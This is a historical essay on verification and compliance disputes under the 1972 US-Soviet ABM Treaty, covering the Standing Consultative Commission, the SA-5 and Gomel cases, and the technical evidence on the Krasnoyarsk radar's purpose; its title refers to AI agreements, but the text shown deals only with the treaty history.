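# Compliance disputes under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972–2002, and what they show for AI agreements

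## What the treaty banned and how each side checked the other

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their national territory against long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, the US Senate approved ratification 88 to 2, and it entered into force on 3 October. The text, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), has sixteen short articles and no expiry date. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, when the United States' withdrawal took effect.

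A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts through space on a predictable arc until its warheads fall on their targets. An ABM system tries to destroy the missile or its warheads on the way. In 1972 such a system needed radars to find and follow the warheads, interceptor missiles to destroy them, and launchers to fire the interceptors. American interceptors then carried nuclear warheads because their designers could not count on a direct hit.

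### Why the two sides agreed to stay undefended

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow, and the US Army wanted a large system of its own. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, the main American opponent of such defences, argued from 1964 that peace between the two countries rested on "assured destruction", meaning that each could still destroy much of the other's cities and industry after absorbing an all-out attack. According to *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, a National Academy of Sciences chapter on the treaty, he and other critics concluded that if one side could shoot down some warheads, the other would add more until enough got through, and that adding warheads cost less than stopping them. The United States had already begun to do something similar, developing missiles with several separately aimed warheads largely in response to the Moscow system,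 according to the same chapter. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave Congress this rationale on 15 June 1972, saying that a limit on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (quoted in Burr (2001), *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified documents).

Missile defences also raised the worry that one country might strike first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have 1,000 warheads each and that each can shoot down 200. If one country waits while the other attacks, 800 warheads land on it. If it strikes first and destroys 800 of its enemy's warheads on the ground, only 200 come back, and its defence stops them all. Without defences those 200 would land, enough to ruin any country. So a defence far too weak to stop a full attack might look good enough to stop a weakened retaliation,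 and in a crisis each government would know that the other could make the same calculation. The argument depends on missiles that an enemy can find and hit, so it is much weaker where a country keeps many of its warheads on submarines, as both the United States and the Soviet Union did.

It is less clear how much this reasoning influenced the people who made the treaty. In a May 1969 memorandum among Burr's documents, Kissinger told Nixon that a complete ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would leave the Soviet Union better able to retaliate. The two men wanted a limited system, called Safeguard, partly as something to bargain with. But Safeguard survived in the Senate that August only because the Vice President broke a tie, and Congress showed little interest in funding more. CIA analysts thought in 1970 that Moscow had cut back its own plans because a determined attack could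 overwhelm the system. So neither government was giving up a defence that would have worked. The Soviet delegation proposed an explicit ban on national defences, and the Americans readily accepted it.

Critics later pointed out that the Soviet Union kept adding offensive missiles after 1972, which is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's rationale. Supporters of the treaty answered that the build-up would have been larger without it, a claim nobody can test.

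### The articles in plain words

| Article | What each side undertook |
|---|---|
| I | Not to deploy an ABM defence of its territory, not to provide "a base" for one, and not to defend a region except as Article III allows |
| II | (Definitions.) An ABM system is one that counters strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars |
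| III | To keep any deployed system inside two small areas (one after 1974), with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each, and with limits on radars |
| IV | To keep test equipment at agreed ranges, with no more than 15 launchers in all |
| V | Not to develop, test or deploy sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ABM systems or components, nor launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly |
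| VI | Not to give other missiles, launchers or radars an ABM capability or test them "in an ABM mode"; to put new early-warning radars only on the national periphery, facing outward |
| VII–VIII | To modernise only within the rules, and to destroy whatever exceeds them |
| IX | Not to transfer ABM systems to other states or deploy them abroad |
| X–XI | To accept no conflicting obligations, and to go on negotiating about offensive arms |
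| XII | To verify by national technical means, and neither to interfere with the other side's means nor deliberately to hide things from them |
| XIII | To set up a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) for questions about compliance |
| XIV | To amend only by agreement, and to review the treaty every five years |
| XV | To give six months' notice before withdrawing, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its "supreme interests" |
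| XVI | To ratify the treaty and register it with the United Nations |

The heads of the two delegations also initialled seven Agreed Statements, lettered A to G, on the day the treaty was signed. The 1985 dispute over interpretation centred on Statement D, which dealt with ABM systems using "other physical principles" such as lasers, and on the word "currently" in Article II.

Article III at first let each side defend its capital and one field of missile silos. A *Protocol to the Treaty* (1974) cut this to a single area. The Soviet Union chose Moscow and the United States chose the silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, though each could switch to the other kind of area once. Within about two years the United States had shut down the Grand Forks site because it judged that the site was of little military use by itself. The Soviet Union kept its site, but 100 interceptors could do little against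 an arsenal of thousands of warheads.

### Radars, lead time and breakout

The drafters took more trouble over radars than over anything else. An older radar points its beam by turning its antenna. According to *Nike-X System*, a chapter of the Bell Laboratories history of missile defence, each such radar in the American Nike-Zeus system of the early 1960s could follow only one object, so every target needed one radar and every interceptor needed another. A large phased-array radar has a fixed face, often as big as a building, covered with small antenna elements. Its computers swing the beam across the sky in a tiny fraction of a second by shifting the timing of the signal from one element to the next. One radar can then search for new objects while following many known ones.

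Safeguard needed two kinds of radar. A long-range radar detected an incoming warhead several thousand miles away and predicted its path. A battle-management radar then tracked the warhead closely and guided an interceptor to it, because the interceptor could not find the warhead on its own. All of this, including telling warheads from decoys, had to happen in 10 to 20 minutes.

Both countries also wanted big radars to warn them of an attack, but an early-warning radar can do much of what a defence's long-range radar does. American negotiators told the Soviet side in July 1970 that its Hen House early-warning radars had "a significant ABM potential" (*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty*, 1972). Neither government would give up its warning of an attack, so Article VI allowed such radars to be built only on the border, facing outward. A radar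 there detects warheads while they are still far away, but it cannot follow them as they come down on a city deep inland, when tracking matters most for defence. It is also easy to destroy at the start of a war. The Department of State (1972), explaining the treaty to Nixon, said the purpose was to minimise the chance that these radars "could contribute to an effective ABM defense of points in the interior".

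Large radars also took years to build, on open sites that satellites could photograph repeatedly, whereas interceptors could be made inside a factory. The time needed to build the slowest part of a banned capability is its lead time, which determines how much warning the other side gets. American officials had this in mind during the talks. *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes*, a Department of Defense paper of October 1971, records the view of the Defense Secretary's office that radar infrastructure was "the fundamental element in controlling the expansion, clandestine or legal, of ABM systems". Other agencies differed over how many radars to allow around Moscow. In 1988 Washington told its delegates, in *National Security Decision Directive 313* (printed in Foreign Relations of the United States), to remind the Soviet side that negotiators had recognised large phased-array radars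 as "the long-lead time elements of a territorial defense". By then the United States was pressing a complaint about one such radar and had a reason to stress the point, but the 1971 paper shows that the idea predated the complaint.

Lead time guards against breakout, the rapid deployment of a banned capability before the other side can respond. The amount of warning depends on the missing part that takes longest to build. A country that starts with nothing must build radars first, which gives its rival years to add warheads or leave the treaty. If the radars already exist, the country needs only launchers and interceptors, and its rival has less warning. Article I therefore forbids "a base" for a national defence as well as the defence itself.

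The same reasoning explains several of the other bans. Mobile systems need little site preparation, and a country could build many of them and deploy them quickly. A limit of 100 launchers is much looser if each launcher can reload rapidly. Anti-aircraft missiles were a particular worry because the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 of them, and upgrading even a small share to be of some use against ballistic missiles would have swamped the limit of 100.

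### Four kinds of line, and what a satellite can check

Under Article XII, each country monitored the other with its own photographic satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Neither had a right to inspect the other's sites. A government that detected something odd could raise it in the SCC, where the other side supplied information "on a voluntary basis". How much this process could settle depended on the kind of limit the treaty had set.

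Satellites were best at checking limits on number and location. An analyst can count launchers in a photograph, measure whether they lie within 150 kilometres of the centre of the permitted area, and see which way the face of a fixed radar points. But Article III limited only interceptors "at launch sites", so spares stored in a warehouse broke no limit and would not have shown up in a photograph.

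Some of the treaty's limits depended on what a device could do. Under the State Department's explanation, a new device that could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar fell under the limits, while an adjunct, which merely helped one of them, did not. Such capabilities are hard to judge from a photograph, which shows a missile's size and shape but gives little evidence of how well it would perform against a warhead. The drafters partly addressed this problem with the phrase "tested in an ABM mode", because remote sensors can follow a test. In April 1972 the American delegation gave examples, such as firing an interceptor at a target that flies like a strategic missile. But this was a unilateral statement, and a capability that nobody tests leaves nothing to observe. In a publication that Harris quotes in *Breakout*, a secret RAND draft from the later 1970s, the US arms control agency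 conceded that a limit on the number of ABM complexes "is easier to verify" than a ban on upgrading air defences.

Harris concluded that Article XII protected satellites only when they were used to check compliance with the treaty, and forbade concealment only when it impeded that checking. A government worried about breakout also wanted to know about research breakthroughs and other things the treaty did not limit, which the other side was largely free to hide.

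The limits that depended on a radar's purpose were the hardest to check. Article II covers radars "constructed and deployed for an ABM role", and Agreed Statement F exempts large phased arrays that track objects in space or serve as national technical means. The same radar might do any of these jobs. In 1988, when the Soviet side proposed to classify radars by their visible features, the American instructions were to answer that such comparisons gave "only ambiguous conclusions" and that the other systems around a radar had to be considered too. This was a bargaining position, but it is consistent with the physics. The periphery rule works because it depends on a radar's location rather than its purpose. The exemption for space tracking made purpose matter again, and the Krasnoyarsk dispute began over that issue.

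If checking and talking both failed, a government could withdraw under Article XV, and it was the sole judge of whether its supreme interests were in jeopardy. On 9 May 1972, before the treaty was signed, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that failure to agree on fuller limits for offensive arms within five years could justify withdrawal. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

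The main disputes came later:

- **July 1983:** The United States raises with Moscow a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia.
- **October 1985:** The Reagan administration announces a broad interpretation of the treaty, under which the ban on developing and testing mobile and space-based systems does not cover new technologies.
- **1987:** Congress restricts tests in the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, to those that fit the older, narrow interpretation.
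- **1988:** American delegates go to the treaty review with orders to refuse any trade of Krasnoyarsk for the US radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England.
- **September 1989:** The Soviet Union offers to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions.
- **26 September 1997:** This is the date that the FAS (Federation of American Scientists) archive gives for documents on defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty had no "precise dividing line" between these and ABM systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.
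- **January 2000:** The Clinton administration proposes amendments that would permit a limited national defence, as NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records in its chronology.
- **13 December 2001:** President George W. Bush announces that the United States will withdraw, and the six months' notice begins.

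## How routine disputes were settled, and why public accusation replaced quiet talks

When the United States found the radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, it and the Soviet Union had been raising their doubts about each other in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) for a decade. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it wanted. The commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year, took turns as chair, and could write to each other between sessions. The SCC had no neutral member and took no votes, so if the commissioners disagreed about whether a radar was legal, the matter stayed open until one government changed its conduct or the other dropped its complaint.

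Much of what outsiders know about the SCC's early years comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a closed hearing with Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, who held the post from 1973 to 1976. An American complaint began when intelligence analysts saw something that might not comply with an agreement. Officials from several agencies reviewed the evidence and set out options, and the President decided whether to raise the matter. Buchheim said the SCC spent only a small part of its time on compliance and most of it on procedures, such as how thoroughly a country had to destroy a launcher for it to stop counting toward the limits.

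Under the SCC's rules, neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Graybeal said the rule's negotiators had made clear that it gave no commissioner a veto over his own government. Washington could publish if it thought doing so served American interests.

### The SA-5 radars

The SA-5 was a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system. The treaty banned testing such equipment "in an ABM mode", but the two sides had not agreed on a definition of that phrase. In its own statement of April 1972, the American delegation counted a radar as tested in an ABM mode if it measured a test warhead re-entering the atmosphere, or took measurements alongside a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same test range. The delegation exempted radars used to guard against accidents (range safety) or to record how a test went (instrumentation).

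In 1973 and 1974 American analysts concluded that an SA-5 radar had been tracking strategic missiles as they came down towards Sary Shagan, the Soviet ABM test range in Kazakhstan. The State Department listed the possible explanations in a July 1979 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing. The radar's operators might have been recording the missile tests, which the treaty allowed. They might also have been gathering data for a new missile defence, or starting to turn the SA-5 into one. Converting the SA-5 would have required many more tests of a different kind and visible changes to the rest of the system, and analysts saw neither. Even so, Graybeal ranked this as the most important of the American complaints for US security.

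The United States brought no compliance complaints to the SCC until a special session in early 1975. When it raised the SA-5, the Soviet side denied having tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or instrumentation, the exemption the Americans had written themselves. "That one may have hurt us," Graybeal told the senators. The radar activity stopped shortly after the complaint. The timing suggests that the complaint had an effect, though the Soviet crews may have finished what they were doing.

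The commissioners then worked on a definition, which they initialled on 1 November 1978. The text stayed secret, but the US government later described parts of it. A radar was "tested in an ABM mode" if it tracked and guided an ABM interceptor. Tracking a strategic missile counted only if the radar did so in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. The two sides also promised not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time at the same range, and not to use air-defence radars as instruments for measuring strategic missiles. The second promise closed the gap that the Soviet side had used in 1975.

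The *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) excluded from the definition radars built and used only as test instruments, but it allowed the most powerful phased arrays of this kind only at ABM test ranges. It also said that a missile that happened to cross a radar's field of view did not count as tracked, and that any remaining ambiguity would come back to the SCC. The Soviet *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* used the same words on these last two points.

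Even after the new definition, Soviet crews kept running air-defence radars at Sary Shagan during ABM tests, in somewhat different ways, and Washington complained again. In the spring session of 1985 the commissioners signed a further understanding on the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. According to accounts published later, neither side could now fire strategic missiles towards a test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. Either side could make exceptions for air safety and hostile aircraft, but had to report and explain them. The 1978 definition had depended on what a radar was doing, whereas the 1985 rule depended largely on whether it was switched on, which is much easier to detect from a distance.

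### Silos, a moved radar and the Soviet complaints

The SCC also oversaw the 1972 Interim Agreement, which froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers. In 1973 American analysts noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at several Soviet missile sites. The Soviets said they were hardened command centres, and eventually laid out the parts of the new facilities where American satellites could photograph them. The United States closed the case in early 1977.

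Another complaint concerned a Soviet ABM radar known in the West as Flat Twin. In 1975 Soviet crews dismantled one at Sary Shagan and rebuilt it on the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet long-range missiles landed in tests. The move was legal only if Kamchatka counted as an ABM test range. Just before the treaty was signed, the American delegation had given the Soviet delegation a list of ranges that omitted Kamchatka, and the Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected it. The Soviet side now said that Kamchatka had always been a test range, and an older ABM radar there gave the claim some support. American officials saw no strategic significance in the move but wanted an accurate record. In response, the Soviet side acknowledged that it had only two ABM test ranges, and the two sides agreed on a clarification of how either could establish a new one.

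The Flat Twin also led to a longer argument over the word "mobile". In 1972 both delegations had accepted that the ban on mobile components ruled out radars that were not "permanent fixed types". A crew could put up a Flat Twin on a prepared site within months, whereas earlier ABM radars took years. A smaller companion radar, the Pawn Shop, fitted in a container the size of a van. The State Department's 1979 report called the new system "clearly not mobile" because it could not be readily moved or hidden. Buchheim told the senators that Washington had never raised the subject in the SCC. By 1987 the Reagan administration was calling the same equipment a potential violation.

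American negotiators had told their Soviet counterparts that "mobile" meant designed to be moved frequently, which favours the earlier judgment. But the drafters had banned mobile systems largely to preserve lead time. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official at the hearing, said the Soviet Union could deploy a launch site of the new system in about six months, compared with four or five years for the Moscow system. So a radar could be legal under the definition and still shorten the warning time that the ban was meant to preserve.

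The Soviet Union also had complaints. From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with shelters of about 2,700 square feet, which kept out the weather but also blocked the view from space. Graybeal considered this the only "real and legitimate" Soviet concern. The United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and, after further objections, stopped using them in May 1979.

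In 1975 the Soviet side asked about Cobra Dane, a large phased-array radar that the United States was building on Shemya Island in the Aleutians. The Americans replied that the radar was for early warning, space tracking and checking compliance, and believed that this had settled the matter. In October 1978 the Soviet side raised the Pave Paws early-warning radars in Massachusetts and California, suggesting that they and other large American radars could form the base for a national defence. The Americans supplied technical data, and the Soviet side "took note".

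Taking note of the matter did not mean agreeing, and ten years later the USSR delegation repeated the complaint in its *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988). The delegation dated the complaint to 1975, although according to the American account, that year's query concerned only Shemya.

The Soviet side raised some complaints mainly to add to its count. One concerned 177 launchers for obsolete missiles that the United States had deactivated by 1966, some of which it had since sold. Graybeal believed that the Soviet side wanted to match the number of American complaints, and Buchheim estimated that the time spent on compliance was divided about equally between Soviet and American conduct.

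### What secrecy bought and what it cost

Buchheim told the senators that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a confidential meeting, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to such language in public. Privacy also made it easier to admit a fault. In 1976 the Soviet side acknowledged, before Washington could raise the matter, that it had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. Graybeal considered the missed deadline a clear breach of the SCC's procedures and the only Soviet violation he knew of. Stoertz thought the admission must have needed approval from the top leadership. Private talks also let the United States confront Moscow over the SA-5 without publicly revealing how it had found out.

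The privacy was never complete. Before the special session of 1975, American newspapers and magazines ran stories about the suspected violations, and the Soviet side protested about the articles in the SCC. The public therefore heard specific accusations without getting specific answers. Senator Edmund Muskie warned at the hearing that people would sooner believe such a charge than a general assurance that everything was in order. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had already told *Reader's Digest* readers that the Soviet Union was flagrantly violating its agreements.

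Congress knew only a little more than the public. Six committees received the understandings reached in the SCC, but they did not see the minutes of the meetings where officials decided which suspicions to raise and which to drop. Senator John Glenn feared that an administration campaigning for a new arms treaty would keep quiet about any violations. Graybeal replied that anyone who believed in a treaty would want doubts cleared up before they grew.

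In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger charged that the SCC had failed to resolve any significant compliance issue and had become "an Orwellian memory-hole" for American concerns. Six years earlier, Graybeal had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the SCC had proved effective at "raising, discussing, and resolving" such questions. He was judging his own work, and there was evidence against him. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, a missile larger than the Americans had said they would accept as a light one, the SCC discussed it and then left it to the negotiators of the next treaty. By 1985 it had also failed to settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute. But Weinberger's claim was too sweeping. The SCC had resolved the SA-5 case, which few Americans who worried about a hidden Soviet missile defence in the 1970s would have called insignificant.

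### The public reports

The United States had published summaries of its compliance cases in 1978 and 1979, and the Soviet Union had objected to the first. These summaries mostly covered activities that had stopped or doubts that further information had resolved. The Krasnoyarsk radar increased the pressure for a harsher public account. In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* complained that the Reagan administration had been "strangely silent" and urged it to document and publicise Soviet violations. Congress then passed a law requiring a report.

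Reagan sent the first one on 23 January 1984. It covered seven matters, from chemical weapons to nuclear tests, but only Krasnoyarsk concerned the ABM Treaty. In an accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library 1984), officials wrote that they had raised all seven with Moscow, in the SCC and elsewhere, and that the Soviet side had not met their basic concerns.

For the next report, Reagan reviewed those seven issues and twelve more, as he recorded in the directive *NSDD 161*. In his message of 1 February 1985, also in the Reagan Library (1985), he added a probable violation of the ban on testing air-defence and ABM equipment together and called the evidence on mobile radars ambiguous, but cleared the Soviet Union on two questions about dismantled missile sites and submarines. By December the administration was charging a "pattern" of noncompliance. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed this as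 an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

Complaints that had been questions to the Soviet government in the SCC also became arguments about American policy when they appeared in public reports. Reagan set out the purpose of the briefings for the public, Congress and allies in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret order of early 1987 since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The briefings were to maintain pressure on Moscow and to "develop support for appropriate responses". He had already given Soviet noncompliance as his main reason for deciding, in May 1986, to stop observing the limits on offensive missiles. Private talks continued, and the public version of the 1987 report contained only issues that Washington had already raised with Moscow.

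Some of the findings were weaker than the word "pattern" implied. In Directive 260 the administration called the evidence on joint testing insufficient for a full assessment, but still judged a violation probable because the incidents were so numerous and consistent. The Bush administration repeated the charge in February 1990, while acknowledging "no known violations" of the definition agreed in 1978. It was judging Soviet conduct by the American statement of 1972, and Graybeal had told the Senate that such unilateral statements did not bind the Soviet side. The United States had a stronger complaint under the separate 1978 promise not to test air-defence and ABM equipment together, if running an air-defence radar during an ABM test counted as testing the radar. Outsiders could not judge this because the text was still secret.

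The directive also attached the same conclusion to every ABM finding, including those where officials admitted that they lacked evidence. Each activity, taken with the others, suggested that the Soviet Union "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory". Adding up small signs has some merit, since a government preparing a breakout might well take steps that each looked innocent, but the other explanations for those steps have to be weighed together too. In 1979 Stoertz had described the quickly deployable radars as a precaution in case either side abandoned the treaty, which is different from deciding to break it.

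### The radar parts at Gomel

In early 1987 Soviet crews dismantled several radars at Sary Shagan. Later that year parts of a Flat Twin radar and an empty Pawn Shop container turned up near an electronics plant at Gomel, in Soviet Byelorussia, and another container appeared near Moscow. Gomel was neither a test range nor the permitted deployment area. When American officials asked about the parts, Soviet officials said they were for civilian use and offered an inspection, which the treaty did not require.

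The administration accepted the offer but did not wait for the inspectors' findings. On 2 December 1987, in a message held by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had committed a further violation by deploying an ABM radar at Gomel. The inspectors finished three weeks later. A State Department spokeswoman said the inspectors "took a lot of pictures" but would not say what they had concluded, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1987). By later accounts, they had found the radars in pieces, as Moscow had said.

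The charge had some basis, because the treaty does not define "deploy". The parts came from a real ABM radar of an unusually mobile design, and they were in a place where no such radar could legally stand. But the administration itself thought it unlikely that they were there to support a defence of Gomel. Graybeal compared the case to the United States returning a radar from its own test range to the manufacturer, Raytheon, and leaving it there in pieces. His reading seems better, since an unassembled radar cannot track anything.

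The inspection did not change the American position. After the treaty review of August 1988, the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) still referred to "illegally deployed radars at Gomel". The USSR delegation answered the next day that technicians were using the radar parts to test and tune antennas for the civilian economy, and that Moscow was ready for a "radical solution". The two sides published separate accounts of this review, whereas they had summed up their 1977 review, held in a special session of the SCC, in a joint communiqué (US-USSR Standing Consultative Commission, 1977).

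In October 1988 the Soviet Union offered to destroy the radar parts. The two governments agreed on procedures in December, Soviet crews did the work that winter, and American inspectors returned to confirm it. The Bush administration accepted in 1990 that the violation was over, though it complained that the crews had not followed every agreed step. The Soviet Union might well have given up these few parts without being accused in public. It had offered the first inspection before Reagan made his charge, and by 1988 it was accepting inspections of its missile bases under a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Defenders of public accusation could still point out that it destroyed equipment it insisted was legal.

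## The Krasnoyarsk radar: telling early warning from missile defence

The two governments disagreed about what a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk was for, whereas the Gomel dispute was over whether some loose radar parts counted as a deployment. American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar in satellite photographs in July 1983, at Abalakovo, a small town north of the city. Russian writers usually call the site Yeniseysk. One building would send out radio waves and another, 840 metres away, would receive the echoes. Both were still under construction, so the analysts had to work out the radar's purpose from the photographs, a map and what they knew of other Soviet radars.

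The radar at Abalakovo could have been built for space tracking, early warning or battle management. A space-tracking radar follows satellites and other objects in orbit, and the treaty let each side put such radars anywhere and point them in any direction. An early-warning radar had to stand on the national periphery and face outward, so one at Abalakovo, which was inland, was illegal. A battle-management radar could stand only in the permitted ABM area around Moscow or at an agreed test range, and Abalakovo was in neither. Washington therefore needed only to rule out space tracking to show a violation, but how dangerous the radar was depended greatly on whether it was for early warning or battle management.

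### The exemption for space tracking

Agreed Statement F, which limited the strength of phased-array radars, left each side free to put a space-tracking radar anywhere. The limit applied to a radar's "potential", which is its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. Neither side could deploy a phased-array radar with a potential above three million unless it was for tracking objects in space or the treaty's articles allowed it for missile defence or early warning. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* gives the same potential for the smaller of the two large ABM radars that a country could have at a missile-silo site. On the American side, the smaller radar was Safeguard's battle-management radar.

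Both factors matter because a radar searching the sky needs power to reach distant objects and a large antenna to pick up their faint echoes. To search the same sky in the same time out to twice the distance, it needs sixteen times the potential. As an invented example, a radar that emits an average of 100,000 watts from a 40-square-metre antenna has a potential of 4 million, which is over the limit. At 50,000 watts, the potential falls to 2 million and Statement F no longer applies.

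The Abalakovo radar was far over the limit. Radars of its type had a transmitting antenna of about 30 by 40 metres (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). An antenna of that size reaches the limit of three million watt-square metres at an average power of 2,500 watts, roughly what an electric kettle uses.

Statement F exempted radars deployed "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space". The exemption was sensible because both countries needed to track satellites, which pass over a country's interior as well as its borders. But the drafters did not limit the number, location, direction or power of these radars, or specify how a government should show that a radar qualified. Satellites and warheads both coast through space, and a radar powerful enough to track warheads at long range can also track many satellites. A government could therefore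 build an early-warning radar inland and describe it, with some accuracy, as a space-tracking radar.

### The Soviet explanation and the satellite evidence

The Soviet commissioner in the SCC, Viktor Starodubov, relied on this exemption when the Americans complained in 1983. He told his American counterpart, General Richard Ellis, that the radar "had the specific mission of tracking objects in outer space". He said it would follow crewed Soviet spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk and help check that both sides were keeping their promises about the use of space. Ellis asked the Soviet Union to stop construction until the two sides had settled the matter, and Starodubov refused. The exchange became public two years later, when *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret American report that the Washington Times had obtained.

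The radar's direction was the first problem with Starodubov's explanation. It faced 40 degrees east of north, while Tyuratam and Plesetsk lie far to the west, behind it. (Gertz's article mistakenly places them to the east.) Soviet crews normally flew orbits that stayed south of about 52 degrees latitude, but the radar stood at 58 degrees and pointed further north. Ellis replied that the radar could not observe these spacecraft reaching orbit or landing. American analysts also found that it would add nothing to existing Soviet coverage of spacecraft on steeper orbits.

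The tilt of the antennas was further evidence that the radar was not meant for space tracking. *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, the American office that studied satellite photographs, compared the tilt with that of other Soviet radars. A satellite can pass at any height in the sky, so the older Soviet satellite-tracking radars had faces tilted back at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, which together covered the sky from one side to the other. Both antennas at Abalakovo tilted back 20 degrees, like the Soviet early-warning radars. On the older Hen House warning radars, that angle was enough to follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it.

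Tilt was much weaker evidence against battle management, because the faces of two battle-management radars near Moscow leaned back 25 degrees, only slightly more than Abalakovo's. A newer radar at Pushkino, which was to guide the Moscow interceptors, differed more clearly. It had four faces, each tilted 30 degrees and facing a different direction, while Abalakovo had one face for transmitting and one for receiving and could cover only one sector.

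Abalakovo was also the fifth radar of a standard design, which Western analysts called the Pechora class after the first site. Its receiving antenna was 95 metres long and would be 86 metres high when finished, the same as at Pechora, and its transmitter matched one at Sary Shagan. Ellis reminded Starodubov that the Soviet side had identified similar radars as early-warning radars. This was probably the best evidence against the space-tracking claim. It was weaker evidence against a battle-management role, because American analysts had once suspected that the whole class might have one. The CIA's earlier note *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora* said that the radars at Pechora and Olenegorsk might be able to manage an ABM battle, though analysts saw no sign that the Soviets meant to put interceptors outside the Moscow area.

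The location and bearing of the radar at Abalakovo supported the early-warning explanation. The other Soviet warning radars didn't cover the north-eastern approach, which missiles from American submarines in the Pacific could use, and this radar did. By 1986 CIA analysts were confident enough of this to describe the radar, in the subtitle of their memorandum *The Krasnoyarsk Radar*, as closing the final gap in early-warning coverage.

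Yet the site was poor for early warning. It lay about 740 kilometres from the nearest border (the photo-interpreters estimated 760), and the radar's beam crossed eastern Siberia before reaching the sea. According to the secret report that Gertz described, the site gave six minutes less warning than one on the north-eastern border would have. That is a large loss, given that Podvig puts the flight time of a submarine-launched missile from the Atlantic to Moscow at 17 to 22 minutes.

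According to Gertz, the report took the lost six minutes as ruling out early warning altogether. That does not follow, because late warning is still better than none, and a government might accept it to avoid the expense of a border site. The report had also charged that the radar filled "the last remaining gap" in Soviet warning coverage. It thus used the early-warning role to reject the Soviet explanation, then dismissed the same role to support the case for battle management.

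Still, the radar's inland location gave some support to the view that it was meant for battle management. The site was better for tracking warheads down to inland targets, and it was fairly close to Soviet missile fields.

### What a two-metre wave can do

The radar's wavelength was the best technical evidence on battle management. Pechora-class radars worked near 150 megahertz, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 2 metres. Podvig gives 1.5 to 2 metres for the type. The radar at Abalakovo never transmitted, so its wavelength is inferred from the design it shared with the others.

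A radar beam spreads as it travels, by an angle in radians roughly equal to the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For a 2-metre wave and an antenna 100 metres across, slightly larger than the real one, the angle is 0.02 radians, or a little over one degree. The beam's width is this angle multiplied by the distance, so at 2,000 kilometres the beam is about 40 kilometres across, and a single echo shows only that the warhead is somewhere inside it.

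When tracking an object, a radar can locate it much more precisely than the 40-kilometre width of its beam. It can compare the strength of the echo in two overlapping beams and estimate where between them the object lies. If the echo is strong, this might reduce the error to a tenth of the beam width, or 4 kilometres in this example. The timing of the echo gives the distance far more precisely than the beam gives the direction. Because a warhead coasts on a predictable arc, computers can also combine many measurements into one path. So a 40-kilometre beam width does not prove that a Pechora-class radar was useless for missile defence.

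Shorter waves are nevertheless much better for guiding an interceptor. At 10 centimetres, about the wavelength Podvig gives for the older Moscow battle-management radars, the same 100-metre antenna would have a beam only 2 kilometres wide at a range of 2,000 kilometres, and tracking would locate the target more precisely still. Designers can instead use a much smaller antenna if they accept a wider beam. Shorter waves also reveal more about an object's shape, which helps to distinguish warheads from decoys. A 2-metre wave shows less of that detail because it is about as long as a warhead.

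Long-wave radars also have difficulty with the upper atmosphere, whose electrically charged layers bend and delay radio waves. The effect grows roughly with the square of the wavelength, so a 2-metre wave, 20 times as long as a 10-centimetre one, is affected about 400 times as much. Nuclear explosions at high altitude make the air there far more strongly charged and can blind a long-wave radar for minutes, an effect called blackout. The defender's own nuclear-armed interceptors might cause blackout in an ABM battle.

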